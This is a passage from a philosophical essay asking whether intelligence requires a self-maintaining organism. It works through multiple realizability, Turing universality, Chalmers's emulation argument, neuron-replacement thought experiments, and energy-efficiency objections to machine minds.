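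The criticism is slightly unfair to the biologists, because closure of constraints is a definite claim about how a cell works, and Hofmeyr's model specifies the molecules involved. The criticism applies better to the last part of Jaeger's argument. He argues that common sense and the ability to reframe a problem belong to living things because living things have agency, but he offers no mechanism that leads from a well-regulated cell to either one.

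López-Díaz and Gershenson propose separating four conditions that other writers treat as one. Autonomy means that a system regenerates its own constraints. Goal-directedness means that its activity tends to keep it viable. Agency begins when the system also anticipates what may happen and adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings accordingly. Open-endedness is a system's ability to change what its future survival depends on, for example by developing a new sense. A system can meet some of these conditions but not others, and López-Díaz and Gershenson want researchers to look for measurable signs of each in both cells and artificial systems.

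They think living things are distinctive, and that the purposes of a hammer or a thermostat come from its users in a way that an organism's do not. But they say, without defending AI, that this difference in purposes cannot by itself separate every organism from every possible machine. Anyone who uses their scheme to argue that software lacks intelligence would have to specify which of the four conditions intelligence requires and show what a system without that condition could not do.

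## How does multiple realizability defend the view?

Defenders of machine intelligence can accept everything the biologists report about cells and agree that every intelligent creature so far has been a self-maintaining organism. They can still argue that a creature's intelligence depends on its organisation and not on its material. Philosophers developed this argument in the 1960s and 1970s. Their main example was pain, so the argument needs some adapting to apply to intelligence.

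### Pain in a human and an octopus

In the 1950s some philosophers proposed that mental states are brain states. On this theory, pain is a certain physical-chemical state of the brain, just as water is H<sub>2</sub>O. Hilary Putnam (1975) argued in *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967 under another title, that the theory was probably false.

If the brain-state theory were true, a single physical-chemical state would have to occur in every mammal, reptile and mollusc in pain, and could not occur in any creature unable to feel pain. Putnam assumed that octopuses feel pain. He admitted that evolution might have produced the same brain state twice, because it had produced nearly identical eyes in octopuses and mammals from different kinds of cells. But the theory was supposed to cover every mental state, so one exception would refute it. Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable"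 that at least one state, perhaps hunger, has a different chemistry in octopuses and mammals.

With hunger as the example, his argument runs like this:

1. If hunger were a particular physical-chemical state of the brain, every hungry creature would have to be in that state.
2. Humans and octopuses both get hungry, and almost certainly no single physical-chemical state accompanies hunger in both.
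3. So hunger is not a particular physical-chemical state of the brain.
4. Hungry humans and hungry octopuses do share a pattern of causes and effects. Lack of food brings hunger on, hunger sends them looking for food, and eating ends it.
5. So hunger is probably whatever state has that place in the pattern, and anything with the same pattern can be hungry, whatever its material.

Steps 1 to 3 are a valid deduction, though some philosophers have since questioned the evidence for step 2. Putnam offered step 5 as a hypothesis. He proposed that pain is "a functional state of a whole organism" and described such states with a machine table. For each state and each set of sensory inputs, the table gives the probability of every possible next state and every possible movement. Two systems have the same functional organisation, relative to a table, if both have states that follow it, even if their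 chemistry differs.

Putnam also dismissed a question that bears on Carrico's charges, whether saying "pain is a brain state" changes the meaning of "pain". He thought nobody had a precise enough notion of a change of meaning to answer it. A Singularitarian who says the same about "intelligence", but starts from a new formula for it, still has to show that the formula picks out what people were talking about before. Putnam, by contrast, was trying to discover the nature of something that humans and octopuses already had.

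He also remarked that functionalism is compatible with dualism, since a body and a soul together could follow a machine table. Carrico is therefore right that this way of describing minds allows for something immaterial, but a functionalist need not believe in souls.

### Shells, banknotes and signatures

In *Special Sciences*, Jerry Fodor (1974) extended the argument from mental states to whole sciences. By "special sciences" he meant those other than basic physics, such as economics and psychology. One of his examples was Gresham's law, the principle that bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same face value but one contains less silver, people spend that one and hoard the other.

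Economists can state laws about monetary exchange, but people have paid with strings of shells, banknotes and cheques, which have nothing interesting in common physically. Someone could define money physically with a very long list, as shells or paper or ink and so on, much as a brain-state theorist could define hunger as either the human state or the octopus state. Putnam thought this move did not deserve to be taken seriously. Fodor's reason was that the items on such a list need not behave alike in any way that a physicist could state as a law. He concluded that economics can have its own laws even though every payment is a physical event. If psychology is similar, a science of intelligence might have laws that apply to both brains and computers.

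Fodor's example also shows that something can be made of many materials and still depend on other conditions. Almost anything can serve as money, but only if people accept it. Similarly, intelligence might be possible in many materials, but only in systems that keep themselves going.

### One table, three materials

A parity checker, which engineers use to catch errors in messages, reports whether it has received an odd or an even number of signals. It needs only two states, and it starts in state E.

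| Present state | Report | State after the next signal |
|---|---|---|
| E | "even" | O |
| O | "odd" | E |

Three signals take the device from E to O, back to E and to O again, so it reports "odd". Only the table defines the letters. E is the state that produces the report "even" and changes to O when a signal arrives.

Several quite different devices could follow this table:

- **Relays.** A pulse of current through an electromagnet flips a switch to its other position. Some stairwell lights work this way, with one push-button to turn them both on and off. E is one position of the switch and O is the other.
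- **Transistors.** An engineer wires two transistors so that whichever one is conducting keeps the other off, and each pulse makes them swap. E is the state in which the left one conducts.
- **Neurons.** Two groups of neurons each keep themselves firing and inhibit the other. A signal excites both, but the group that was already firing has tired, so the rested group takes over. E is the state in which the first group fires.

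These devices all have the same functional organisation relative to the table. But when the power fails, the switch stays where it was, while the transistors lose their state at once. Neurons without oxygen also lose their state, and soon die. The table leaves out these differences because they don't affect parity while the device is working.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theories of consciousness, calls this way of leaving out detail "coarse-graining", which means treating many different physical conditions as the same state. Its co-authors include Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who devised the formula for universal intelligence, and Anil Seth, who suspects that consciousness depends on life. The survey also warns against confusing multiple realizability with substrate independence, the claim that any material able to run the right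 computation will do. Multiple realizability requires only that more than one material will do, just as a saucepan can be made from copper, steel or clay but not from butter.

A shared table can also be too little evidence of intelligence. Suppose a device keeps a running total of its signals, with a separate state for every number. If we group the even totals into one state and the odd totals into another, the device also follows the parity table. Putnam acknowledged that one system can follow many tables, and even that everything is an automaton of his kind under some description. So to show that a computer could be intelligent, we need to show that it shares with a brain the table that matters for intelligence, not just any table.

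Nobody has written that table. A blogger, Murphy (2025), discusses Putnam's comparison between an electrical computer and one made of cogs and wheels, which can go through the same sequence of states. Murphy doubts that the lesson carries over to minds, and objects that even for computers we need to know exactly what the states are. This doesn't refute Putnam, who said it would be utopian to expect the details yet. But we know that three materials can follow the parity table because we wrote the table first, so the parity checker illustrates his claim without supporting it.

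### What Turing's universal machine adds

In 1936 Alan Turing described a universal machine, which can do the work of any other machine of its kind. It reads a coded copy of the other machine's table, followed by that machine's input, and works out step by step what the other machine would do. Given the parity table and three signals, it arrives at "odd". Modern computers are also universal, except that their memory is limited.

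Putnam's argument from multiple realizability allows that some other material might have the right organisation, but it doesn't identify which. Turing's result adds that if a program can capture the organisation, an ordinary computer with enough memory and time can run it, without anyone having to build a new device. Without this result, defenders would have a case for artificial minds of some sort, but not for intelligent software.

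The "if" is important, because Turing's result doesn't show that intelligence is a computation. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can compute anything that a person could work out by following a systematic procedure. It doesn't follow that brains work by systematic procedures, and Chandaria and colleagues cite the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, who calls this mistaken inference the "Church–Turing fallacy". A different and more controversial thesis holds that a Turing machine could simulate any physical system as accurately as anyone liked. Even that isn't enough. Chandaria and colleagues list three claims that a defender of computational minds needs:

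- A computer could in principle calculate whatever the brain does that is relevant to the mind.
- A computer that people could actually build could do it in a reasonable time.
- The simulation would preserve the functional organisation on which mental states depend.

The physicist Roger Penrose rejects the first claim because he thinks the brain exploits quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Most scientists disagree. The survey cites a calculation by Max Tegmark that delicate quantum states in the brain would last at most about 10<sup>−13</sup> seconds, whereas neural activity takes thousandths of a second or longer. If quantum effects did matter, the second claim would also be doubtful, because the computing resources needed to simulate them on ordinary computers grow exponentially with the number of particles.

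The third claim is the most relevant to the dispute about organisms. People often object that a simulated hurricane doesn't make anything wet. Chandaria and colleagues answer that a simulated calculator does add 2 and 2. Whether a simulation has the property it simulates depends on whether that property belongs to the physical material or to the abstract organisation. They conclude that people who use the hurricane argument assume an answer about consciousness without arguing for it.

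The calculator comparison helps defenders more with intelligence than with pain. A simulated mathematician's proof is as good as any other, but if a simulated patient prints "my tooth hurts", the words alone don't establish that it is in pain.

### Chalmers's three arguments

David Chalmers supplies two arguments that machines will behave intelligently and one that they could be conscious. His main argument about behaviour is the emulation argument. In Chalmers's 2010 article it goes roughly as follows:

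1. The human brain is a machine, meaning a complex system of parts that interact according to laws.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate this machine closely enough to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour.
3. If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.
4. So there will be human-level AI before long, unless something prevents people from using this ability.

"Before long" means within centuries, so it is only weak evidence against the claim that existing efforts to emulate brains fall far short of a human brain. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers thought it more than likely that by 2100 people would be able to simulate individual cells and their connections very well. He allowed another century for any remaining structure that matters, and a third century for the body and its surroundings. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates".

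Chalmers stipulates that, for this argument, intelligence is a matter of behaviour. This performance definition protects step 3 from the objection that a perfect imitation of a thinker might not think. He points out that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were "truly conscious or intelligent".

Chalmers answers several other objections by allowing the machine to include whatever the critic thinks is missing. If Penrose is right that the brain relies on quantum processes, Chalmers argues, engineers can build artificial systems that use the same processes. Three of the commentators in 2012 feared that AI would lack something crucial: understanding (Susan Greenfield), embodiment (Francis Heylighen) or culture (Chris Nunn). Chalmers replied that his argument does not depend on equating intelligence with information-processing, and that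 engineers could supply a body and a culture, if necessary by simulating a brain's surroundings along with the brain.

These answers are good support for the claim that people can make an intelligent machine, but they don't show that software can be intelligent without the dynamics of a living organism. A device that exploited Penrose's quantum processes wouldn't be ordinary software, and an AI that had everything its critics demanded wouldn't show that intelligence is possible without those things.

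The emulation argument still challenges these critics. An accurate emulation of a brain and body, including a simulated metabolism, would answer questions as the original person did, even though the computer would not digest anything or heal. Anyone who accepts steps 1 and 2 must therefore accept that intelligent behaviour doesn't require actual self-maintenance. At most, it requires a calculation of how self-maintenance affects behaviour. The argument doesn't settle whether trained software, which has neither self-maintenance nor such a calculation, could behave as intelligently.

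Chalmers's other argument about behaviour is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, perhaps through artificial evolution. The critic Arkady Plotnitsky replied that natural evolution may have been too complex to imitate. Chalmers answered that people need only a relevantly similar process that leads to an intelligent system, not a repeat of the whole history.

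Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a subtler problem. The evolution of intelligence on Earth is weak evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because even if it evolved on only one planet in an enormous number, the beings who wonder about it would still find themselves on such a planet. Octopuses add a little evidence, because they evolved considerable intelligence separately from our ancestors, and we could be here asking the question even if they hadn't. Chalmers took the argument from evolution seriously but gave it a secondary role.

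Evolution is also an awkward example for arguing that intelligence doesn't require an organism. As Mossio and Bich stress, natural selection needs things that already survive and reproduce, so everything intelligent it has produced has also been alive. Chalmers requires a process that is similar to evolution in the relevant respects, and the two sides disagree about whether life is one of them.

Chalmers's argument about consciousness, in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), uses an operation like the one in Moravec's story, in which chips replace a person's neurons one at a time without changing their behaviour. If the final system has no experiences, they must have vanished suddenly or gradually. A sudden loss would mean that replacing a single neuron took the person from a full mental life to none. If the experiences faded, halfway through the person might see a washed-out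 pink while sincerely reporting a bright red, without any fault in their reasoning. Chalmers found both outcomes implausible and concluded that the experiences would remain.

Someone who thinks consciousness is biological can accept that the patient's experience fades and say that the patient is wrong about what they experience, which is strange but not impossible. More importantly for the dispute about organisms, the patient still has a living body after the operation, one that breathes, digests and needs to keep warm. The thought experiment removes living tissue from the brain but not an organism's dynamics from the whole system.

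### Functionalists who require an organism

Multiple realizability allows the right organisation to exist in other matter, but it leaves open whether that organisation includes self-maintenance. Putnam's own hypothesis gives some support to including it. He thought a creature capable of pain would need preferences, an ability to learn from experience, and sensors that normally signal damage to its body, so his machine table describes something with a body to protect. His real examples were also all living things. A human and an octopus may differ in the chemistry of hunger, but both have a metabolism and repair their own tissues.

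Self-maintenance can be part of a table. Suppose we give the parity checker a battery and add a rule that it stops counting and goes to a charger when the charge is low. Engineers could still build it from relays or transistors, so the new table is multiply realizable too. But a device with no energy supply to look after couldn't follow it. A programmer could write software that keeps a number labelled "charge" and stops counting when the number is low, but the two sides would disagree about whether that was self-maintenance.

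A critic of AI can therefore be a functionalist. Chandaria and colleagues use "organismic functionalism" for the view that consciousness requires functions such as self-maintenance and regulating and sensing the body's internal state. They chose "organismic" over "biological" because systems not ordinarily called biological might perform these functions. An organismic functionalist could accept that a machine made of metal and plastic was conscious, provided that it had to work to stay in existence and regulated itself accordingly.

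This position answers the complaint that critics of AI are merely prejudiced in favour of living tissue. It also shows how much functionalists can disagree. The survey describes systems at five levels: behaviour, computation, the causal structure of the hardware, the self-maintaining organism, and the organism together with its environment. In an illustrative calculation, Chandaria and colleagues take an optimist's reading of the evidence about today's language models. The probability that the models have the capacity for consciousness is 0.79 if most of the weight goes to behaviour and computation, and 0.10 if most of it goes to the last two levels. These figures rest on stipulated inputs, so they aren't measurements, but they differ only because the levels are weighted differently, not because the evidence has changed.

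The survey presents organismic functionalism as a view about consciousness. A critic who uses it to argue that software can't be intelligent has to extend it to intelligence, and the arguments for it don't transfer easily. Its supporters argue that a system isn't conscious if nothing matters to it. Even if that is true, it gives no reason to think the system can't do tasks that require intelligence, such as finding a flaw in a contract.

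### Counting past ten

Other critics argue that abstract thought grows out of practical skills such as reaching for a cup or finding the way round a room, so a machine without a body like ours could never truly think. In the interview *Artificial Bodies and the Promise of Abstraction*, the philosopher Peter Wolfendale (2021) replies that these critics confuse what enables thinking with what limits it. People locate a noise using shortcuts suited to the distance between their ears, but it doesn't follow that all thought consists of such shortcuts. Similarly, a child may learn to count on ten fingers and go on to count past ten.

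Wolfendale's best example is a theorem by Stephen Smale, which implies that a sphere can be turned inside out without creasing if its surface can pass through itself. No physical ball can do this, and at first nobody could picture how it would work. Several mathematicians eventually found a way by working together, and one of them, Bernard Morin, was blind. They could all think about the same sphere without picturing it in the same way. Wolfendale calls this "the promise of abstraction" and sees no good reason why humans, aliens and AIs couldn't collaborate in the same way.

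The example shows that mathematical thought isn't tied to one particular sense, but not that a thinker can do without a body, since Morin had one and made clay models with his hands. Wolfendale doesn't claim otherwise. He separates three roles that the body plays in thought: it gives thinking a physical basis, connects the thinker causally with an environment, and provides an immediate practical grip on that environment. He argues that different things could play these roles, so an isolated human brain might operate an android from a distance. This applies multiple realizability to bodies, and it supports the case for robots and virtual bodies more directly than the case for a program that only reads and writes text.

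Wolfendale also distinguishes between the body a person experiences when acting and the body a biologist studies. Nobody is aware of their mitochondria when they reach for a cup, but a well-fitted artificial hand can come to feel like part of its user, even though it isn't alive. This is a good answer to critics who start from the experience of having a body, because metabolism plays little part in that experience, but it doesn't answer Jaeger, whose argument depends on what cells do, whether or not anyone is aware of it.

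### Which side has to prove what?

Defenders say that critics must show that self-maintenance matters to solving problems. Computational functionalists, who think that the right information-processing is enough for a mind, make a similar reply about consciousness. They hold that regulating a body is part of how consciousness happened to evolve in animals and isn't essential to it. The reply is easier to defend for intelligence, because we can test whether a system solves a problem but have no agreed test for whether it feels anything.

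Anyone who claims that software cannot be intelligent is saying that something it lacks is necessary, and ought to be able to name a task that goes wrong without it. Chandaria and colleagues make a suggestion of this kind in what they call the most speculative part of their survey. They regard consciousness and intelligence as independent in principle, but suggest that an agent with something at stake would have motivation that didn't depend on an external reward, and would therefore persist and adapt in unfamiliar situations.

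The critic needs a claim like this, which researchers could test. They could build two robots with the same body and training, leave one to manage its own power and repairs, and have technicians look after the other. If the first coped better with unfamiliar tasks, that would be evidence that self-maintenance helps. It wouldn't show that self-maintenance is necessary, because some other kind of training might make the second robot just as persistent.

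Singularitarians who predict that software will become more intelligent than people also need evidence that the organisation software can have is sufficient for intelligence, and multiple realizability doesn't provide any. The critic's burden of proof is harder to meet, at least if intelligence is defined by performance. A single program that could do everything intelligent people can do, without any self-maintenance, would refute the claim that self-maintenance is necessary, but even if many programs failed, the critic would still have to show that they failed because they weren't alive, and not because of poor design or too little training.

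## Is multiple realizability true of intelligence?

Defenders of machine intelligence usually take multiple realizability for granted, and so do most philosophers. Polger and Shapiro (2023) write in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization* that by the mid-1970s the rival theory, that mental states are brain states, had about as many supporters as the flat-Earth hypothesis. Polger and Shapiro are sceptical of multiple realizability. Since the late 1990s, they and several other philosophers of science have asked whether anybody has found the same mental capacity in two relevantly different mechanisms, and they think many of the famous examples fail.

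The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* distinguishes multiple realization, where different systems actually share a capacity, from multiple realizability, which means only that they could. Singularitarians need only the possibility, but it is hard to be confident of it without any actual cases.

### Coarse minds and fine brains

In *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale (1999) argued that the thesis looks obvious only because philosophers describe minds in less detail than brains. The word "hungry" covers both an octopus hunting a crab and a person who has missed lunch, but philosophers expect a "brain state" to be specified down to the chemistry. At these different levels of detail, almost any two animals will share a mental state and differ in their brain states.

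If we describe both the mental states and the brains in fine detail, the mental states differ too. The clerk wants toast, feels guilty about wanting it and decides to wait until one o'clock, and the octopus does none of this. If we describe both coarsely, the brains also have much in common. Bechtel and Mundale pointed out that neuroscientists routinely rely on such similarities, since much of what they know about human vision began with experiments on cats and monkeys.

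"Intelligence", defined by performance, is a coarse term. An equally coarse description of a brain might be "a network of simple units whose connections change with experience", which also fits a trained neural network. On that description, the brain and the software have the same kind of mechanism, so intelligence is not multiply realized. At a finer grain the mechanisms differ, and so, no doubt, does how the person and the program are intelligent. Neither description rules out intelligent software. Bechtel and Mundale were defending the idea that mental states might be brain states, and a Singularitarian can accept that idea if "brain state" is loose enough to include some states of computers. But the Singularitarian can't argue that the material makes no difference just because one word covers both people and octopuses.

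David Lewis had answered Putnam in 1969 by comparing pain to the winning number in a lottery. There is only one winning number each week, but it can be 03 one week and 61 another. Pain could likewise be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs. Other philosophers gave temperature as an example from physics. In a gas it is the average energy of the molecules' motion, in a plasma it is something else, and even a vacuum, which contains no molecules, can have what everyone accepts as a real temperature.

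Jaegwon Kim agreed with Lewis that such identities could hold separately for each kind of creature, but argued in 1992 that findings about one kind may then not carry over to another. His example was jade. People call two different minerals jade, and we learn nothing about one by testing a thousand pieces of the other. If "intelligence" covers one thing in people and another in computers, we can't assume that findings about people apply to computers. A Singularitarian who expects a program to be good at everything because it is good at mathematics and programming therefore needs separate evidence that abilities correlate in software as Spearman found they do in people.

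### When do two corkscrews work differently?

In *Multiple Realizations* (2000), Lawrence Shapiro argued that two mechanisms are different realizations only if they differ in properties that help them do their job. He didn't count a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design as different realizations, because all either metal contributes to pulling the cork is enough rigidity. A waiter's corkscrew and a winged corkscrew do count, because the first levers against the lip of the bottle and the second lifts the cork with a pair of toothed arms.

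By this standard, a silicon brain that copied everything relevant about a living one would not be a second realization, just as the aluminium corkscrew is not. This weakens Putnam's argument but hardly affects the Singularitarian view, because the silicon brain would still think.

Shapiro also posed a dilemma. Two mechanisms that do the same job are a case of multiple realization only if they differ in some relevant way, but if they do, they may have little in common except that job. All corkscrews remove corks, for example, but they share little else, which leaves little to base a science of corkscrews on.

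In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Polger and Shapiro turned the idea into four conditions. Two systems realize the same capacity in different ways only if:

1. some science or model classes them as the same kind of thing;
2. another science or model classes them as different kinds;
3. the features that make them different are among those that enable them to do what they have in common;
4. the differences amount to more than the ordinary variation among things that do that job.

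Their opponents have often cited an experiment on ferrets, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes. Researchers redirected nerve fibres from the animals' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and the ferrets could still, in some sense, see, apparently using auditory tissue. But they saw much worse than normal ferrets, so it is doubtful that they had the same capacity, as the first condition requires. It is also doubtful that the mechanism was of a different kind, as the second requires, because their auditory cortex had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex. To the extent that the ferrets' sight was normal, the tissue seems to have become more like normal visual tissue.

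The sceptics are right about this case, but it still gives functionalists some support, because tissue that would have processed sound became organised for sight once it received signals from the eyes.

Computer chess meets the conditions better. Judged by tournament results, Deep Blue and a grandmaster belong in the same class, as very strong players, but a psychologist would put them in different classes. Deep Blue examined up to about 200 million positions a second, while a grandmaster considers a few promising moves. They differ in how they find good moves, and much more than one grandmaster differs from another. So the ability to win at chess is multiply realized. Deep Blue and the grandmaster may have little else in common, as Shapiro's dilemma suggests, but that doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict the result of a match.

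Polger and Shapiro suspect that people find multiple realizability obvious because they think of the mind as software. In their 2023 paper, they object that scientists can describe something mathematically even if it isn't a computer. Digestion, for example, is a function with undigested food as input and digested food as output, but that is a poor reason to call the stomach a computer. Neuroscientists' models of the brain leave out most of the physical detail. It doesn't follow that the brain carries out a procedure that doesn't depend on the missing detail.

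This is a good objection to the argument that because brains run programs, computers can run the same ones. It does not apply to a program like Deep Blue, which nobody copied from a brain.

*Aliens, Octopuses, and Robots, Again* raises similar doubts about large language models. It argues that such systems do not exceed what theorists of the late 1960s and early 1970s anticipated, and arrived later than they expected. Because these theorists foresaw machines that could converse, they required more of a mind than conversation. They held that mental capacities depend on one another. For example, someone who believes that it is raining will take an umbrella if they want to stay dry and remember where they left it. On this view, a system with no wants or memories could not have that belief in the ordinary sense. The abstract concludes that language models "do not yet realize a full psychological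 theory".

That may well be right, and it is a reason not to say that a language model believes or wants things just as a person does. But an intelligence explosion requires only the ability to design better machines, which a system might have without most of the other traits that accompany it in people.

### Crows, parrots and octopuses

The best natural evidence for multiple realizability comes from clever animals that are only distantly related to us. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are* notes that people once called crows "feathered apes" because they use sticks as tools and solve difficult problems. Irene Pepperberg worked for thirty years with an African grey parrot named Alex, who could identify colours, shapes and quantities and grasped more abstract ideas such as "same" and "bigger". Birds do this without the six-layered cortex that mammals have. Octopuses differ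 from us even more, with most of their neurons in their arms. Their last common ancestor with humans lived more than 500 million years ago and could only have had a very simple nervous system.

Biologists call the arrival of separate lineages at similar traits convergent evolution. Here it shows that considerable intelligence doesn't depend on one particular brain layout. Sceptics can ask whether these animals really have the same capacity. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly denies that anyone could rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, and points out that a squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns. But Polger and Shapiro's first condition doesn't require two animals to match in every respect. Alex's grasp of "bigger" and a child's are similar enough for a psychologist to test both.

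The evidence that intelligence can be realized in different materials is weaker. Crows, octopuses and people all think with neurons, which exchange chemical signals and depend on a living body. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, observes that animal brains can be arranged in many ways, with or without a cortex, while some features of nervous activity are common to very different species. Evolution has therefore produced several designs in nearly the same material. We should expect this even if other materials would work equally well, because natural selection had no opportunity to use silicon. The animals show that many anatomical details are not necessary for intelligence, but they leave open whether living cells are.

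### What a replacement neuron would have to do

In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, the philosopher Rosa Cao (2022) argues that what a part does limits what it can be made of. Almost anything heavy can serve as a paperweight, but fewer materials can serve as a window pane, which has to be transparent, rigid and weatherproof at once. Many things could replace a neuron if it were just a switch that either fires or doesn't, but Cao argues that it does far more. It has many more jobs than a window pane, and several of them depend on particular chemicals.

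- **Nitric oxide.** Some neurons release this gas as a signal. It passes through cell membranes and affects cells in the neighbourhood, whether or not they have a connection to the neuron that released it. An artificial part would have to produce the gas at the right moments and respond when other cells produced it.
- **Energy molecules.** ATP carries energy inside every cell, but brain cells also release it to signal to one another. When ATP breaks down it yields adenosine, which acts on receptors of its own. Guanosine is chemically similar to adenosine, but its effects only partly overlap, so an engineer couldn't simply substitute one for the other.
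- **Supporting cells.** Astrocytes are brain cells that aren't neurons. They help to regulate the connections between neurons, and in fruit flies they directly control some behaviour, including the startle response. Neurons can't survive without such cells.
- **Self-modification.** Neurons change as they work, so a part that always gave the same response to the same signal would soon stop matching the neuron it replaced.

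Suppose an engineer swaps a single neuron for a chip, as in Chalmers's thought experiment. If the chip only sends and receives electrical pulses, some of its neighbours will not get signals they need. The engineer can add a supply of gas, then receptors, then a way for the chip to alter itself, but each addition makes the chip more like a cell. Cao concludes that the brain's metabolism and its handling of information are too closely intertwined to keep one without the other. Calculating the chemistry instead of reproducing it is possible in principle, but she notes that simulating even one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a massive amount of computation.

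Engineers have been more successful with the electrical side. *A silicon neuron* (Mahowald and Douglas, 1991) described a low-power circuit that imitates the currents behind a nerve impulse in real time. This works because electricity flows through silicon devices and cell membranes in physically similar ways. Later chips mimic particular rat neurons, and researchers are using such a device to adjust breathing and heart rhythms in live rats and sheep, according to The Transmitter's *Artificial neurons may repair damaged cells and circuits*. USC Viterbi's *Artificial neurons developed by USC team replicate biological function* describes a part in which silver ions moving through an oxide take the place of the ions, such as sodium and potassium, that a living neuron moves.

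The chips in rats and sheep show that living tissue can sometimes work with a part that performs only some of a neuron's functions. The silver ions show that different chemistry can perform at least one of those functions. None of these devices does everything on Cao's list, so they don't refute her claim about whole brains.

Godfrey-Smith, who credits Cao with changing his mind, thinks it makes no sense to speak of a perfect functional duplicate of a brain in other hardware, because functional similarity comes in degrees. If a process in the copy takes a millisecond longer, the copy is slightly different, and such differences will accumulate as more neurons are replaced. Chalmers replies that brains are noisy, so a neuron given the same task twice will produce results that vary within some range. An artificial part that stays within that range performs as well as the neuron reliably can.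 Godfrey-Smith answers that neurons' activity keeps changing how they work, and that comparing single operations misses effects that build up over time.

Godfrey-Smith may be right about duplicates, but intelligence doesn't require duplication. No two people have brains that match to the millisecond, and one person's brain works differently before and after a cup of coffee, yet these differences don't destroy intelligence. To show that an artificial part won't work, a critic has to identify a difference that impairs reasoning, and a difference in timing doesn't necessarily impair it. Godfrey-Smith admits that his argument leaves open the possibility that a computer of present-day design could reproduce everything that matters much.

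Cao says that her doubts apply mainly to the whole collection of an organism's mental states. She is "agnostic, or even optimistic" about specific capacities under restricted conditions, and she mentions striking successes. She does reject the argument that problem solving must be multiply realizable because an answer is the same whether a machine speaks it or displays it on a screen. In her view, people who argue this way confuse the output with the process. A chess move can take many physical forms, but it doesn't follow that the thinking behind it can. This is a fair objection to anyone who defines intelligence by process. On a performance definition, though, a system only has to give good answers to a wide enough range of problems, and it can have the same ability as an organism through a different mechanism.

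So her argument is a serious problem for emulation and a minor one for trained software. Singularitarians who expect to copy a brain have to say how much chemistry the copy needs, while those who expect training to produce intelligence have to show that it produces a broad range of abilities and not just a collection of narrow ones.

### Twenty watts and two megawatts

Thagard (2022), in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, complains that philosophers of mind have ignored the electricity bill. His argument, in outline, is:

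1. Information processing in the real world depends on energy.
2. Energy depends on material substrates.
3. So information processing depends on material substrates.
4. So substrate independence is false.

Thagard, a philosopher, acknowledges that this isn't strictly a deduction, since A can depend on B and B on C without A depending on C. The step from 3 to 4 is also too quick. Boiling water takes energy, but a gas ring and an electric element can both boil it, even though they supply that energy by quite different material means. Thagard claims only that substrate independence fails in some important real cases, and he supports this with facts about brains and computers.

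The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy. Thagard accepts the view of some researchers that our ancestors could get enough energy for such a brain only after they learned to cook, because cooked food yields more energy for less effort. He estimates that the brain runs on around 20 watts. In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta quotes a more recent figure of about 17 watts, compared with about 2 megawatts for a large computing cluster. Thagard also cites an estimate by Chris Eliasmith and Terrence Stewart that an artificial neural network the size of a human brain would need half a gigawatt on 2020 computers, roughly the output of a nuclear power station.

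Some engineers build neuromorphic chips, which imitate features of the brain to save power, such as by using artificial neurons that consume energy mainly when they send a signal. IBM's TrueNorth chip has a million of these neurons and runs on 70 milliwatts. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so matching that number would take about 86,000 chips, drawing about 6 kilowatts in total.

| System | Power | Number of brains that could run on it |
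|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 17 W | 1 |
| 86,000 TrueNorth chips | 6 kW | about 350 |
| Large computing cluster | 2 MW | about 120,000 |
| Brain-sized network on the computers of 2020 | 500 MW | about 29 million |

TrueNorth's neurons are much simpler than real ones, and the calculation leaves out the power needed to connect the chips, so 6 kilowatts is not an estimate of what an artificial brain would use. The calculation does show that power use depends heavily on how engineers design the hardware.

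Brains also use little energy to learn. At 17 watts, a brain uses about 3,000 kilowatt-hours in its first twenty years, which a 2-megawatt cluster would use in an hour and a half. But a cluster can serve many people at once, so comparing it with one brain isn't quite fair. If it did the work of 120,000 people, it would use no more power than their brains.

These figures are strong evidence that brains are extraordinarily efficient, but they don't show that less efficient machines can't be intelligent. The first steam engines wasted nearly all the energy in their coal and still pumped water out of mines. High energy use may delay the Singularitarian's forecast or limit the number of intelligent machines, and an emulation that needed its own power station would be poorly suited to starting an intelligence explosion. Thagard himself allows that full artificial intelligence "might be achievable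 by engineering feats that ignore how human minds work".

Chirimuuta gives a more careful version of the argument. She calls a system practically medium independent if some formal description of it accounts for its behaviour and engineers could feasibly carry out that description in a fundamentally different material. Digital computers have this property because their designers worked to provide it. She argues that it requires extra energy, since a process that exploits the particular properties of its material can do the same job with less. Animals had to fuel their brains with food, so evolution would have favoured medium-dependent solutions, which use less energy. She concludes that human-like artificial general intelligence won't arrive without dramatic breakthroughs in bioengineering or in new kinds of inorganic computing.

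Another philosopher, Zoe Drayson, objects to arguments of this kind. She says that computation is by definition the carrying out of a formal system, so a computation in neurons is as medium independent as one in a laptop. Chirimuuta replies, persuasively, that engineers invented digital computers to carry out formal systems but brains didn't evolve for that purpose, and that a useful mathematical model of the brain doesn't prove that the brain is following it.

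But her conclusion depends on what "human-like" includes. She is asking what it would take to match the brain's combination of robustness, adaptability and energy efficiency, and silicon might well fail that test on energy alone. None of the definitions of intelligence in common use requires low power consumption, though Chollet says that researchers could add energy to his. A machine that solved every problem people can solve but used a thousand times as much electricity would be wasteful but still intelligent. The need to save energy explains why brains evolved to work as they do, but an engineer with access to the electricity grid isn't under the same pressure.

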